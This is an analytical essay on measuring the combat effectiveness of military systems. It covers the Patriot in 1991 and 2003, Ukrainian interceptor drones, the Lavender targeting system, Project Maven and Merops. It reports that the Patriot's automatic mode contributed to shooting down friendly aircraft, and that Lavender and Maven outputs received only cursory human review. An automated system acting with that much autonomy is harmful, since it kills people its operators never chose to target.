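The best-documented case is Raytheon's Patriot, an anti-aircraft missile that the U.S. Army later modified to stop ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired a longer-range version of the Soviet Scud at Israel and Saudi Arabia. On January 18 the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, told reporters that a Patriot had destroyed the one Scud fired at Dhahran. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) collected such statements for Congress. Later claims were smaller, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* and a later review by physicists, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999).

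| Date | Official success rate |
|---|---|
| During the war | 100% |
| March 1991 | 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel, 59% overall |

All the later figures count engagements. An engagement is the launch of one or more Patriots at one Scud, whatever the result. About 80 Scuds came down in or near the two countries, Patriots engaged about 44 of them, and the Army counted 26 successes. In September 1992 the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, found strong evidence for only about four. The choice of denominator changes both results:

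| What counts as an attempt | Number | Rate with 26 successes | Rate with 4 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Scud that arrived | about 80 | 33% | 5% |
| Each Scud engaged | about 44 | 59% | 9% |
| Each Patriot fired | 158 | 16% | 3% |

Each of these denominators is valid. People in a city under attack care about the first, and an officer ordering missiles needs the third. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, told Congress that the Patriot's deputy project manager considered the number of missiles fired irrelevant to effectiveness, but that the audit agency disagreed. The House committee found that crews had fired at least 45% of the Patriots at debris or false targets. That leaves at most 87 missiles for 44 Scuds, or about two per Scud, which is what crews normally fired. A rate per engagement doesn't reflect the wasted missiles. On a strict reading, it also leaves out any Scud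 that a battery never fired at because of a fault, and Hildreth notes a few such cases.

Confirming the outcomes was harder. A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays it with metal pellets, so a flash in the sky proved only that the Patriot had exploded. The battery's computer reported a probable kill if the missile detonated where the target should have been. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the pellets were likely to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still report a probable kill. Davis found several cases where crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The batteries did not routinely record data, apparently because the Army feared that recorders would cause malfunctions.

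The Army therefore relied heavily on damage reports from the ground, and treated the absence of damage as evidence of a kill. In Saudi Arabia this evidence came largely from one engineer, who spent 24 days there and covered about a third of the engagements. He reached the sites days or weeks later, when crews had often filled the craters and removed the debris. Many Scuds fell in the desert or the sea, where an explosion might go unseen. Some Scuds also broke up in flight or failed to explode even though no Patriot had engaged them. The Army would have counted these as successes if a Patriot had been nearby.

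The people doing the scoring had a stake in the result, since most came from the Patriot program office, with paid support from Raytheon. Hildreth thought one could argue that they had settled many gaps and contradictions in favor of a kill. They also assumed from successful peacetime tests that Patriots could be expected to destroy Scuds. To that extent, the combat record was not independent of those tests.

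GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the engagements in which the Army was most confident of success, a quarter of the total. The evidence was strong for about 9% of all engagements, and included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it, and radar tracks showing a sudden slowdown and debris. For the other 16%, the evidence was mainly computer data that a Patriot had come close and reports of no ground damage. GAO concluded that the data needed to determine whether the remaining Patriots had hit or missed did not exist.

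Claims about weapons other than the Patriot had similar problems. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many postwar claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or unverifiable.

### Postol and the television footage

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, set off the public dispute with an article in the winter of 1991–92. He found more ground damage in Israel after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate. He and his colleague George Lewis then examined news footage of the interceptions.

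According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), experts in universities, industry and government considered television footage too coarse to show whether a Patriot had hit a Scud. The cameras recorded 30 frames per second. Between two frames a Scud moved about 70 meters at high altitude and 33 meters lower down, but a Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 meters to destroy the warhead. The experts also objected that one camera cannot measure depth, and that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together.

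The experts were right that such footage cannot distinguish a near miss from a hit, but Postol and Lewis used it mainly to find large misses. Each Patriot left a bright, nearly stationary fireball when it exploded. They measured the distance from the fireball to the Scud in the first frame that showed the fireball, and called the attempt a clear miss only if that distance was at least three times as far as the Scud moved between frames. The Patriot could have exploded up to one frame earlier, when the Scud may have been closer by one frame's movement. A clear miss was therefore a miss of at least two frames' movement, which is 65 to 140 meters depending on altitude.

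By this rule, 24 of 32 interception attempts were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so Postol and Lewis looked at what happened next, such as whether an object flew on and exploded on the ground. They scored 29 engagements in all, including Scuds with less complete footage, and found 28 failures, one undecided case and no destroyed warheads.

Sullivan and colleagues, whom the American Physical Society had asked to examine the dispute, judged the method sound. The Army's 59% success rate allowed for only 18 failures in the whole war. Postol and Lewis still had 26 after possible duplicates and the undecided case were removed, so the two counts could not both be right. However, the reviewers had not measured the footage themselves, and one of them doubted that the bright object in it was always the warhead. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), two of them Raytheon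 engineers, published a rebuttal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. In 1994 the Defense Department had turned down a proposal for a joint study using its classified data.

The two critical findings are compatible, because the four kills with strong evidence could be among the engagements that nobody filmed. If both are correct, the success rate was between 9% and 41%. It would reach 41% only if every engagement outside the 26 failures succeeded, which is very unlikely. Moshe Arens, Israel's defense minister during the war, later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, whereas the Army's 40% success rate implied about six.

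### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

The figures for Ukraine's interceptor drones vary as widely as those for the Patriot, but most of them could be true at once. DroneXL, a trade news site, reports a "confirmed 80–90% hit rate" against Shaheds for two models, the Octopus and the Sting. Zhluktenko (2026), an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, puts the rate for practiced crews at around 50% or higher in *Lessons from Ukraine for Defending Gulf Airspace from Shaheds*. Levytska (2026), in *Over 70% of Russian attack drones in Kyiv downed by interceptor drones*, quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying that interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, which works out to about 24% per sortie.

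The most likely explanation is that the rates are measured from different points in a flight. If the 80–90% rate covers only flights in which the interceptor reached an enemy drone and attacked it, 1,500 kills required between 1,670 and 1,875 attacks, or 26% to 30% of the sorties. On the other flights, the crew may have found nothing, lost the video link, run out of battery or arrived after another unit had shot the drone down. A 50% rate would fit if crews got close enough to try in about 3,000 sorties. But DroneXL does not define its rate, so this is only a guess at what "confirmed" covers.

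The difference affects how many interceptors an army needs to order. To destroy 100 Shaheds, it would plan for about 118 launches at an 85% success rate, but 420 at February's rate per sortie. It would need fewer than 420 interceptors if those that found no target could land and fly again.

Other published percentages measure different things:

| Figure | What it divides |
|---|---|
| Over 70% | Shahed-type drones around Kyiv that interceptors destroyed, out of all such drones there (or possibly only those shot down) |
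| About 30% | Drones that interceptors destroyed, out of all drones Ukraine destroyed |
| 87% | Long-range drones that all defenses together stopped, out of 5,059 that Russia launched in February |

The 30% figure comes from Ukraine's Air Force, as reported in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). It is the interceptors' share of drone kills, so it would rise if Ukraine's guns and missiles did worse, even if the interceptors did no better. It also depends on which drones are counted. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian air defenses down over 30,000 aerial targets in February* lists 3,238 Shahed-type drones, 682 reconnaissance drones and 26,008 drones of other types. The interceptors' 1,500 kills in February are 38% of the first two groups combined but 5% of all three, so the Air Force's "every third enemy drone" probably leaves out most of the small ones.

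The 87% figure comes from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and measures the whole defense, including radars, missiles and truck-mounted machine guns. Small Wars Journal's *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites it alongside the February sorties as a "genuinely compelling performance record" that explains the Gulf states' interest. But a buyer of interceptors gets only one part of the defense that produced the 87%. The same article describes a Ukrainian network of more than 10,000 sensors that detect low-flying Shaheds.

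Kills can increase without any improvement in the success rate. In March, Ukraine destroyed more than 2,300 aerial objects in about 9,800 sorties. Kills and sorties had both risen by nearly 55%, so the ratio of kills to sorties was again about 24%. Ukraine was intercepting more drones because it was flying more missions, but RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine boosts drone interception rate by 55%, army chief says* (2026) reported the increase as a higher interception rate.

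Video is more useful here than it was in 1991, because the pilot steers by a camera on the interceptor. The recording can show what the interceptor was chasing and how close it came. It can help distinguish a Shahed from the cheaper decoys Russia sends with it, which matters because Syrskyi's 1,500 drones were "of various types". But the explosion destroys the camera, so the last frame may show only that the two aircraft were very close. A second camera or wreckage on the ground would be better evidence of a kill, and would help stop two crews from claiming the same one.

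Video corrects only the number of successes, however good it is. The number of flights that missed can't be worked out from a thousand confirmed hits unless the army also keeps recordings of the misses.

The choice of missions also affects the rate. Zhluktenko says that results vary with the weather, the operator's experience, jamming and the density of the attack. If commanders send their best crews to Kyiv, the rate there will be too high to apply to the rest of the country. Jet-powered Shaheds can outrun current interceptors, according to DroneXL. If crews don't launch at drones they cannot catch, a success rate per sortie leaves those drones out. The omission would matter much more against an enemy that switched to jets than against one with only the slower model.

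### Lavender's reported 90% accuracy

Counting is harder still when the system classifies people, because there may be no physical event to confirm the answer. Lavender is an Israeli military system that reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) that, about two weeks into the war, staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its sweeping use.

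The army disputes this description, calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" in a statement quoted by Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems, and the 90% figure comes from unnamed officers describing a check that has not been published.

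If the account is accurate, the check was better than the Patriot's in one respect, because the staff drew a random sample and knew how many cases they had reviewed. With 300 people in the sample, chance alone would move the result by only about 3 percentage points either way. But the figure is Lavender's precision, the share of the people it marked who were affiliated, and does not measure how many militants it missed. If the army marked 30,000 people, a 10% error rate would mean 3,000 were wrongly marked.

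The result also depends on what the reviewers meant by "affiliated". According to Longreads (2024), the system was known to mark some people with only a loose connection to militant groups. Suppose the reviewers counted 270 of 300 people as affiliated, but 60 of those had only loose ties and the other 210 were active fighters. Precision would be 90% under the broad definition and 70% under one that counted only active fighters, even though the system's output would be the same. An army with different rules on whom it may attack could not rely on the 90% figure without reviewing the sample again.

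The reviewers may also have repeated Lavender's mistakes if they relied on the same intercepted messages and informants' reports. An independent check would need information that Lavender had not used, such as captured membership records.

The figure also would not hold in another population. As with the vehicle detector, precision would be lower where militants were rarer. The error rates would probably change too, because the patterns of contact and movement that suggest Hamas membership in Gaza may mean something else in another society. These rates may have changed even within Gaza as the war displaced most of its people.

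Human review might not have caught the errors. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

### What a usable record contains

To be useful to another army, a record should have one entry for each attempt, including those that failed before the weapon fired. For an interceptor drone, the entry should begin when the crew receives the order to launch. If the flight ends early, the crew should record the reason, so that a buyer can calculate the success rate per order, per launch or per attack. The record should also include enemy drones that crews saw but could not engage.

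Each entry should record the outcome, the evidence for it, who judged it, and any other weapon that fired at the same object. Hildreth recommended adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown" to the Army's categories, which had required nearly every engagement to be recorded as a definite result. If 100 attempts include 40 confirmed kills, 35 confirmed failures and 25 unknowns, the success rate lies between 40% and 65%. That range is more useful than a single figure based on a guess about the 25 unknowns.

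Combat records should include the conditions that could change the result and might differ elsewhere, such as weather, light, jamming, the type of target, the source of the radar cue and the crew's experience. Without these details, analysts cannot reweight the results to match the conditions in a new theater.

Dates and software versions are just as important and easy to record. The Army changed the Patriot's software before the first units left for the Gulf in August 1990, and twice more after the Scud attacks began, so the official success rate averages the results of several versions. By 1999, Patriots in the field had further software changes and new fuses, and Sullivan and colleagues declined to extrapolate from the 1991 results to those units without understanding the changes in detail. If a developer retrains a model every few weeks, each version would need a separate count, and the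 version on sale could have only a few dozen attempts.

Crews under attack won't have time for all this. Sullivan and colleagues suggest assigning technical staff to units to collect performance data, and having people outside the program office and the manufacturer analyze it. Much of the record would have to stay secret in wartime, but a seller could still show a trusted buyer every attempt from a few weeks that the buyer picked at random. That would be better evidence than a large selection of successful videos.

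### Faults that only combat reveals

Few armies will ever have such a complete record, but a rough one can still show what went wrong, because one well-documented failure is enough to prove that a fault exists, even when the total number of attempts needed to calculate a success rate is unknown. Sullivan and colleagues criticize the Army's figures, but they write that the Gulf War provided far more experience with the Patriot, under more realistic conditions, than any test range could.

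The Patriot had done well in peacetime tests, but Iraq's modified Scuds flew faster than the Soviet missiles it was designed to stop, and they tended to break up as they reentered the atmosphere. During the war, an Israeli team with American and Raytheon members studied the interceptions and found that the system could not distinguish warheads from debris and that its fuse worked poorly at such high closing speeds. Engineers then changed the software to reduce false targets, which did not require knowing whether the success rate was 9% or 59%.

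The worst failure was at Dhahran, where a Patriot battery that had been running for more than 100 hours searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud, which destroyed a barracks. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced this to a clock-related software error that made tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. A trial lasting a few hours would probably have missed the error. Army officials had received Israeli data showing the loss of accuracy two weeks before the attack.

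## Systems observed in a second theater

### The Patriot's return to Iraq

The Patriot faced Iraqi missiles again in March and April 2003, during the invasion by the United States and its allies. It met none of the Scuds that had been so hard to intercept in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq instead fired the Ababil-100 and the al-Samoud-2, which were slower and easier to shoot down, as Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, pointed out in a report covered by *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003).

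A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, later reviewed the system's performance. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that nine ballistic missiles threatened areas under Patriot protection and that the batteries engaged all nine. They appear to have shot down all nine, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. That is far better than even the Army's figure for 1991. But the Arms Control Association noted that the newest interceptor, the PAC-3, made only two of the nine kills. The rest of the improvement must have come from upgrades to older versions, missiles that were easier to hit, or both, and the total doesn't show how much each contributed. It also excludes Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles, which the Patriots could not handle.

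Patriot batteries also mistook an American and a British fighter for enemies and shot them down, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a Patriot system wrongly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Two of the eleven missiles and aircraft that Patriots shot down, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The Patriots' 100% success rate against ballistic missiles does not reflect these errors.

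Both figures make sense when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for an enemy. Over 20,000 flights, it would make two such mistakes, however many missiles the enemy fired. If it shot down those two aircraft and nine missiles, friendly aircraft would make up nearly a fifth of its kills, compared with a fraction of a percent if it shot down nine hundred missiles.

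According to SpaceNews, the board concluded in its summary that the Patriots had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the shootdowns, and that their crews should have had more say in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones worked poorly. The Army also could not combine the Patriot radar's data with data from other battlefield sensors, which might have exposed the mistakes.

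Highly automatic operation suits defending a fixed site against many missiles at once, because a crew would have no time to judge each one. In 2003 it prevented fewer losses and put more friendly aircraft at risk. The board also contrasted the offensive war in Iraq with the Cold War plan to defend Europe, though it did so to argue for a more mobile Patriot that could keep up with advancing troops.

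Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and that its members were puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. The long dispute over Patriot's 1991 success rate is unlikely to have helped, because it was about Scuds and neither side's figure measured the danger to friendly aircraft.

### Project Maven in Somalia

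In the Patriot's case, a weapon's automatic mode faced a different mix of objects in the sky. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, tests more directly whether a recognition model still works in a new theater. It began in April 2017 and aimed to use software to search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. For the first demonstration, which cost $120,000, a startup trained a model on unclassified drone videos, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

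Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, wanted the software in the field by the end of that year, and the team got it to special operations forces in Somalia. The operators found it useless and disconnected it. They later found, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

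A tool with that error rate can still be useful to an analyst who is already watching the video. The analyst can dismiss a false detection in a second or two, and finding one hidden gunman may justify dozens of false alarms. The same precision would be unacceptable in a weapon that fired at whatever the model marked.

Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, explained the early errors at a conference in May 2018. According to C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, he said a model trained on one region's data might make "a few silly mistakes at first" when used in another, such as mistaking a palm tree for a person.

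To fix this, the team added a "train AI" button to the analyst's display. When an analyst saw a mistake and pressed the button, the software saved the video frames from just before and after that moment. The team took those frames out of the theater and had people, including airmen waiting for security clearances, label them correctly. The developer retrained the model on the new labels and sent it back to the field. This took about a day or less, which was faster than Floyd had expected. In Africa Command, where the first model went, staff retrained it six times in five days.

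Floyd gave no accuracy figures from before and after those six rounds, so his account shows that the repair was fast but not how much it improved the model. This kind of retraining probably also reduces false alarms more reliably than misses. An analyst can easily see that a palm tree marked as a person isn't one, but a person the model failed to mark is much harder to notice, and the analyst won't press the button for an error they haven't noticed.

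The display also let operators set how confident the model had to be before it alerted them. Some might want only detections with at least 80% confidence, while others might accept 20% to catch things a person would overlook. This control is sensible if the confidence scores are accurate, but the Air Force's missile-recognition trial suggests that detections scored at 80% may not be correct 80% of the time in a new theater.

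By then Maven's managers had stopped expecting one model to work everywhere. Floyd said that an algorithm tailored for one area "won't be perfect for another area of the world", and that operators would choose among models for different regions. The team mainly relied on retraining models quickly in each new theater, much as the disaster-mapping platform needs a new model for every scene. Quick retraining works only if somebody in the new theater has time to correct mistakes, and if errors in the first week do no serious harm.

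### Project Maven in Ukraine

Maven spread to more than 60 sites during 2018. By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had added satellite photographs to drone video and fed its detections into a shared map called Maven Smart System. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used this system to help Ukraine find Russian forces. The system had technical difficulties at first, but by May the corps was frequently passing on what it called "points of interest", each with a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. On some days it passed on 70. The record was 267 in one day, as Kraus recounts from Manson's book.

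*NYT* (York, 2024), an April 2024 Kyiv Independent report on American newspaper coverage, cites Bloomberg for the claim that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven and 30% for Maven in snow. The report does not give the number of images or the date of the test.

A system can identify tanks less reliably than a soldier and still find more of them, because it can examine far more images. Suppose each image contains one tank. A soldier who has time to study 100 images and identifies 84% of the tanks finds 84. Software that processes 1,000 images and identifies 60% finds 600. The software would also produce many false detections, so its value depends on how well people remove them.

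That check may be weaker than the soldiers' 84% suggests. One officer described agreeing with the software "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" The 267 points the corps sent also reflect the work of its analysts and other intelligence. The count doesn't show how many points were real Russian positions, how many Ukraine attacked, or how many the analysts would have found without Maven.

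Snow is the clearest case here of a change in conditions making a model perform worse. If 60% is the rate without snow, a winter in which half the images showed snow would bring the average down to 45%. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with the corps and its contractors, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. Soldiers and developers were used to doing this because they already worked in 90-day cycles of development, exercises and feedback. The study gives no figures for the improvement, and it isn't clear whether the 30% rate in snow dates from before or after it.

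More than one version of Maven was also in use in the same war. York, citing the *New York Times*, notes that Ukraine had a version that did not rely on the most sensitive American intelligence. A rate measured with all the American data might not hold for an ally that received only part of it.

These accuracy figures are now more than two years old, and developers have changed the software a great deal since. The newest public figures measure volume. The United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The system drew on 179 data sources in the Middle East by 2024, and developers have since added language models to the older image-recognition software. CSIS describes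 its performance as dramatically better than in 2024, but gives no identification rate for Iran, in desert or anywhere else. The high rate of strikes shows that the software, data links and staff worked together fast, but not what share of the identifications were wrong.

### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

Maven's analysts could inspect its output and report its mistakes to the developer. A small attack drone with automatic final guidance operates without such review once jamming cuts its radio link. It stores the appearance of the object the operator picked and steers toward whatever in the picture matches.

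*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), an assessment for the Institute for the Study of War, cites reports that Russia's Lancet-3 had trouble locking onto targets automatically in late 2023 and early 2024. In one video, a Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage suggests that Lancets struck some artillery and rocket launchers, but it doesn't show them attacking camouflaged ones.

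Ukrainian developers had similar problems. One, who had tested such drones for almost two years, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". Automatic final guidance normally worked on long-range fixed-wing drones. On the small quadcopters used at the front, it had trouble following moving objects, and the cameras could not recognize anything from 500 meters away. Both kinds of drone faced the same enemy in the same theater, so a different aircraft and camera were enough to change the result.

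Where the enemy puts its jammers matters as much. The head of one Ukrainian manufacturer said in 2024 that Russia had placed them along the front line instead of beside the equipment they protected, so crews struggled to keep a connection from the moment of launch. An automatic lock can't help a drone that loses its connection before its camera can see a target. At 100 kilometers an hour, the last 500 meters take 18 seconds, and the operator needs a working link for the whole flight before that. A developer who had tested the software against a jammer parked next to a tank would have been right that it worked there, but wrong to expect the same result at the front.

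Both armies turned to a much simpler remedy, drones that trail an optical fiber. Jamming doesn't affect a signal in a cable, so the pilot can steer all the way. Vision guidance has improved since Stepanenko wrote, but in the meantime the armies solved much of the problem without it.

A foreign design could also do well in these conditions. The American Merops uses its own sensors to home in on an enemy drone when jamming cuts its links. A German company that helps produce it credits it with downing more than 4,000 Russian drones, according to C4ISRNET's *Video shows a Ukrainian unit running down a Russian Shahed* (2026). In November 2025 Brigadier General Curtis King, who commands US Army air defenses in Europe, conservatively estimated that it accounted for 40% of all Shahed kills in Ukraine. Neither source is neutral, but the record would be substantial even if they exaggerated greatly.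 Merops has an easier recognition task than a quadcopter hunting a tank, because a Shahed has a hot engine and flies a fairly straight course against open sky, while a tank crew can hide among trees and wreckage.

### How quickly a record goes out of date

Even a system that stays in one theater can lose its advantage within weeks. Ukraine intercepted 34% of incoming Russian missiles in August 2025 but only 6% in September, although Russia launched fewer that month. The Moshe Dayan Center, a research institute at Tel Aviv University, cites these figures from the *Financial Times* and attributes the drop partly to missiles that had begun to maneuver in the last phase of flight instead of following an ordinary ballistic path. Against such missiles Ukraine relies on Patriot batteries, the same system that stopped all nine of Iraq's in 2003.

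A buyer who averaged the two monthly rates would get 20%, which was too low for August and far too high for September. More data from before the change would not have helped. The buyer needed to know when the missiles began to behave differently, which Russia had strong reasons to hide.

Other Russian countermeasures have had little real effect, according to Forces News' *Ukraine exporting interceptors and expertise to counter Iranian drone strikes*. These include flying Shaheds at low level and fitting some with rear-facing cameras to look out for interceptors. How much to discount an older record therefore depends on what the enemy changed and whether the system relies on it, so it would be a mistake to subtract a fixed percentage for every month of age. A new trajectory matters a great deal to an interceptor that must predict where a missile will be. Rear-facing cameras help a drone evade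 interceptors only if it can respond to what the camera detects.

Adaptations can also spread between theaters. The Moshe Dayan Center reports that Iran used Russian technology and tactics from Ukraine in its 2026 attacks on the Gulf. This makes Ukraine's experience more relevant in one respect, because its crews have already faced those tactics. But Iran could also enter a war with a countermeasure that took Russia years to develop.

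### Merops from Ukraine to the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the US-Israeli operation against Iran began, an Iranian drone struck Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. A US Army investigation found that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed that had evaded the defenses there (Arab Times, *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses*, 2026). Merops had not yet arrived, so the attack isn't evidence against its performance. Fortune (2026) reported that later that week one US official called the response to Iran's drones "disappointing", and others confirmed that Merops would soon be sent because of its success in Ukraine.

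Rozouvan reports in *US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations* that more than 20 Merops systems went to the Middle East and were operational within two weeks of Iran's first counter-strikes. The Army sent 10,000 interceptors, which would be 500 per system if divided evenly among 20. In a mass attack, the number of launchers, radars and trained crews would probably limit the defense long before the interceptors ran out.

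In Poland in November 2025, soldiers trained on Merops with the RPS-42 radar. Partners in the Middle East might not have that model, so the Army added others. A defense official told Rozouvan that the additional radars had been particularly helpful with "multiple projectiles in the air". This is evidence that the new arrangement was useful, but the claim comes from the buyer and includes no figures.

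#### One interception in five months

In April, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the interceptors had "protected U.S. troops". Altman (2026), in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*, observed that Driscoll did not say exactly where the interceptors were, how often crews had used them or how many Shaheds they had shot down. In the week of July 20, American forces shot down a Shahed over Kuwait with Merops. Dubovyk (2026), in *US Downs Shahed with Ukraine-Tested Merops Drone*, describes this as their first combat interception with the system.

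If it was the first, Driscoll's statement in April needs explaining. Crews from another country may have made earlier kills, the Army may have kept some kills secret, or he may have meant only that the interceptors were ready. A shaky ceasefire had also begun on April 8, leaving fewer Shaheds to shoot at. The only public evidence of kills by American crews in the new theater was a single Shahed nearly five months after the war began.

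A single interception in Kuwait is not enough to establish Merops's success rate there. UNITED24 Media attributes to Business Insider an estimate that Merops succeeds against Shahed-type drones about 95% of the time. A system with that rate would probably hit on its first attempt, but a system with a 50% rate would do so half the time. The number of launches before the hit in Kuwait is also not public. If nine had failed, the hit would suggest a rate of 10%.

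Later official figures don't fill the gap. In August the commander of the Army's missile defenses said that his forces had neutralized more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones during the operation, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. He did not break that total down by weapon. By then there had been no major attacks for several weeks, so there was little new evidence to collect. The figure the Pentagon announced in November, more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, counts deliveries to the region during the year, as reported in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

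Meanwhile Merops had become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the Army's plans and budget. *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026) reports that this took just 142 days. The Army may have secret results from the Gulf that justify the decision, but the public evidence still comes overwhelmingly from Ukraine.

#### Reasons to expect good results

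The strongest argument for transfer is still the similarity between Russia's Shaheds and Iran's. The weather should also help, because interceptor drones work better in good conditions. Forces News therefore expects them to perform better in the Gulf than in Eastern Europe. This is reasonable for rain, ice and low cloud, but it leaves out dust and the effect of hot surroundings on thermal cameras.

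Merops is also fairly easy to operate. It needs a small crew, a few days of training and an Xbox controller, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine-tested U.S. drone downs Iranian Shahed over Kuwait*. But Forces News reports that Ukrainian interceptor teams learn the job in a few weeks because most already have combat experience, and that crews in Qatar, Jordan or Saudi Arabia would need longer. Ukraine's results may therefore reflect years at the front that training times don't include.

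#### Distance, speed and maneuver

Ukraine is about the size of Texas, which gives its defenders time to follow a Shahed and hand it from one layer of defenses to the next. Defenders in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates have much less distance to work with. Suppose a radar first detects a drone 30 kilometers away, the crew takes three minutes to launch, and the interceptor flies straight at the drone at 280 kilometers an hour, roughly the speed reported for Merops.

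| Drone's speed | Distance from the site when they meet | Time left if the interceptor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 193 km/h (ordinary Shahed) | 12 km | 3 min 45 s |
| 300 km/h (jet-powered) | 7 km | 1 min 27 s |

After missing an ordinary Shahed, the interceptor could turn around and catch up, or the crew could launch another. It could not catch the jet from behind, and the crew would hardly have time for a second launch. If the radar detected the drone at 100 kilometers instead, the crew would have about 14 more minutes against the jet and could try several times. The interceptor is the same in every case, so a kill rate measured where crews have long warning will overstate the rate where they have little.

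Altman cites a Ukrainian defense technology group that considers Merops fast enough to intercept jet-powered drones such as Russia's Geran-3, which can exceed 300 kilometers an hour. The numbers above are consistent with that if the interceptor approaches from the front and somebody detects the drone early. The drone that killed the six soldiers in Kuwait was jet-powered, so a record against ordinary Shaheds does not cover one of the most important threats in the new theater.

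Maneuvering targets are another weakness. In a Romanian field test in April 2026, Merops failed an interception, and the military attributed the failure to "target maneuvering". Footage from June also showed interceptors failing to bring down a Russian drone. C4ISRNET reports both failures, citing a Greek publication that still ranked Merops among the most effective cheap weapons of the drone war. Two failures out of an unknown number of attempts don't establish a rate any more than one success does. But they are a reason to test performance against maneuvering targets, particularly since Russian missiles had already defeated much of Ukraine's defense by maneuvering late.

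#### Systems that would not connect

The best-documented problem in the new theater was incompatibility between systems. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who manages the Army's purchases of missiles and air defenses, said in CSIS's *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026) that manufacturers had called their products interoperable, but when the equipment was combined in the field "they wouldn't work together". The Army saw this in exercises in Europe and in the war with Iran. It had to send engineers forward to rewrite code so that one system could use another's data, while soldiers who had expected a working defense waited.

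Lozano did not name the products, so his account isn't evidence of a fault in Merops. It does show how a system with a good combat record can perform worse in a new theater even though every component works as before. Ukraine's sensor network contributes to an interceptor's record there. If a radar in Kuwait detects the same type of drone but sends its position in a format the control station can't read, the crew may never launch the interceptor.

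The Army responded with an event called Operation Jailbreak at Fort Carson, Colorado. Companies had to disclose how their systems exchange data and make those systems work with everyone else's, starting with counter-drone equipment. The work then moved to a permanent laboratory in Alabama. Lozano now sends any company with a promising new sensor or weapon there before he will discuss buying it. Such a laboratory can find incompatible software cheaply and far from the enemy, but it can't reproduce the Gulf's weather, a tired crew or Iran's next change of tactics.

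### Model, threat, network or crew

| Case | What mainly decided the result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Network and crew: poor identification, unshared sensor data, too much autonomy | The board advised a larger role for crews |
| Maven in Somalia | Model | Retraining on local video |
| Maven in Ukraine | Model, with analysts compensating for its errors | Joint work by soldiers and developers on weather |
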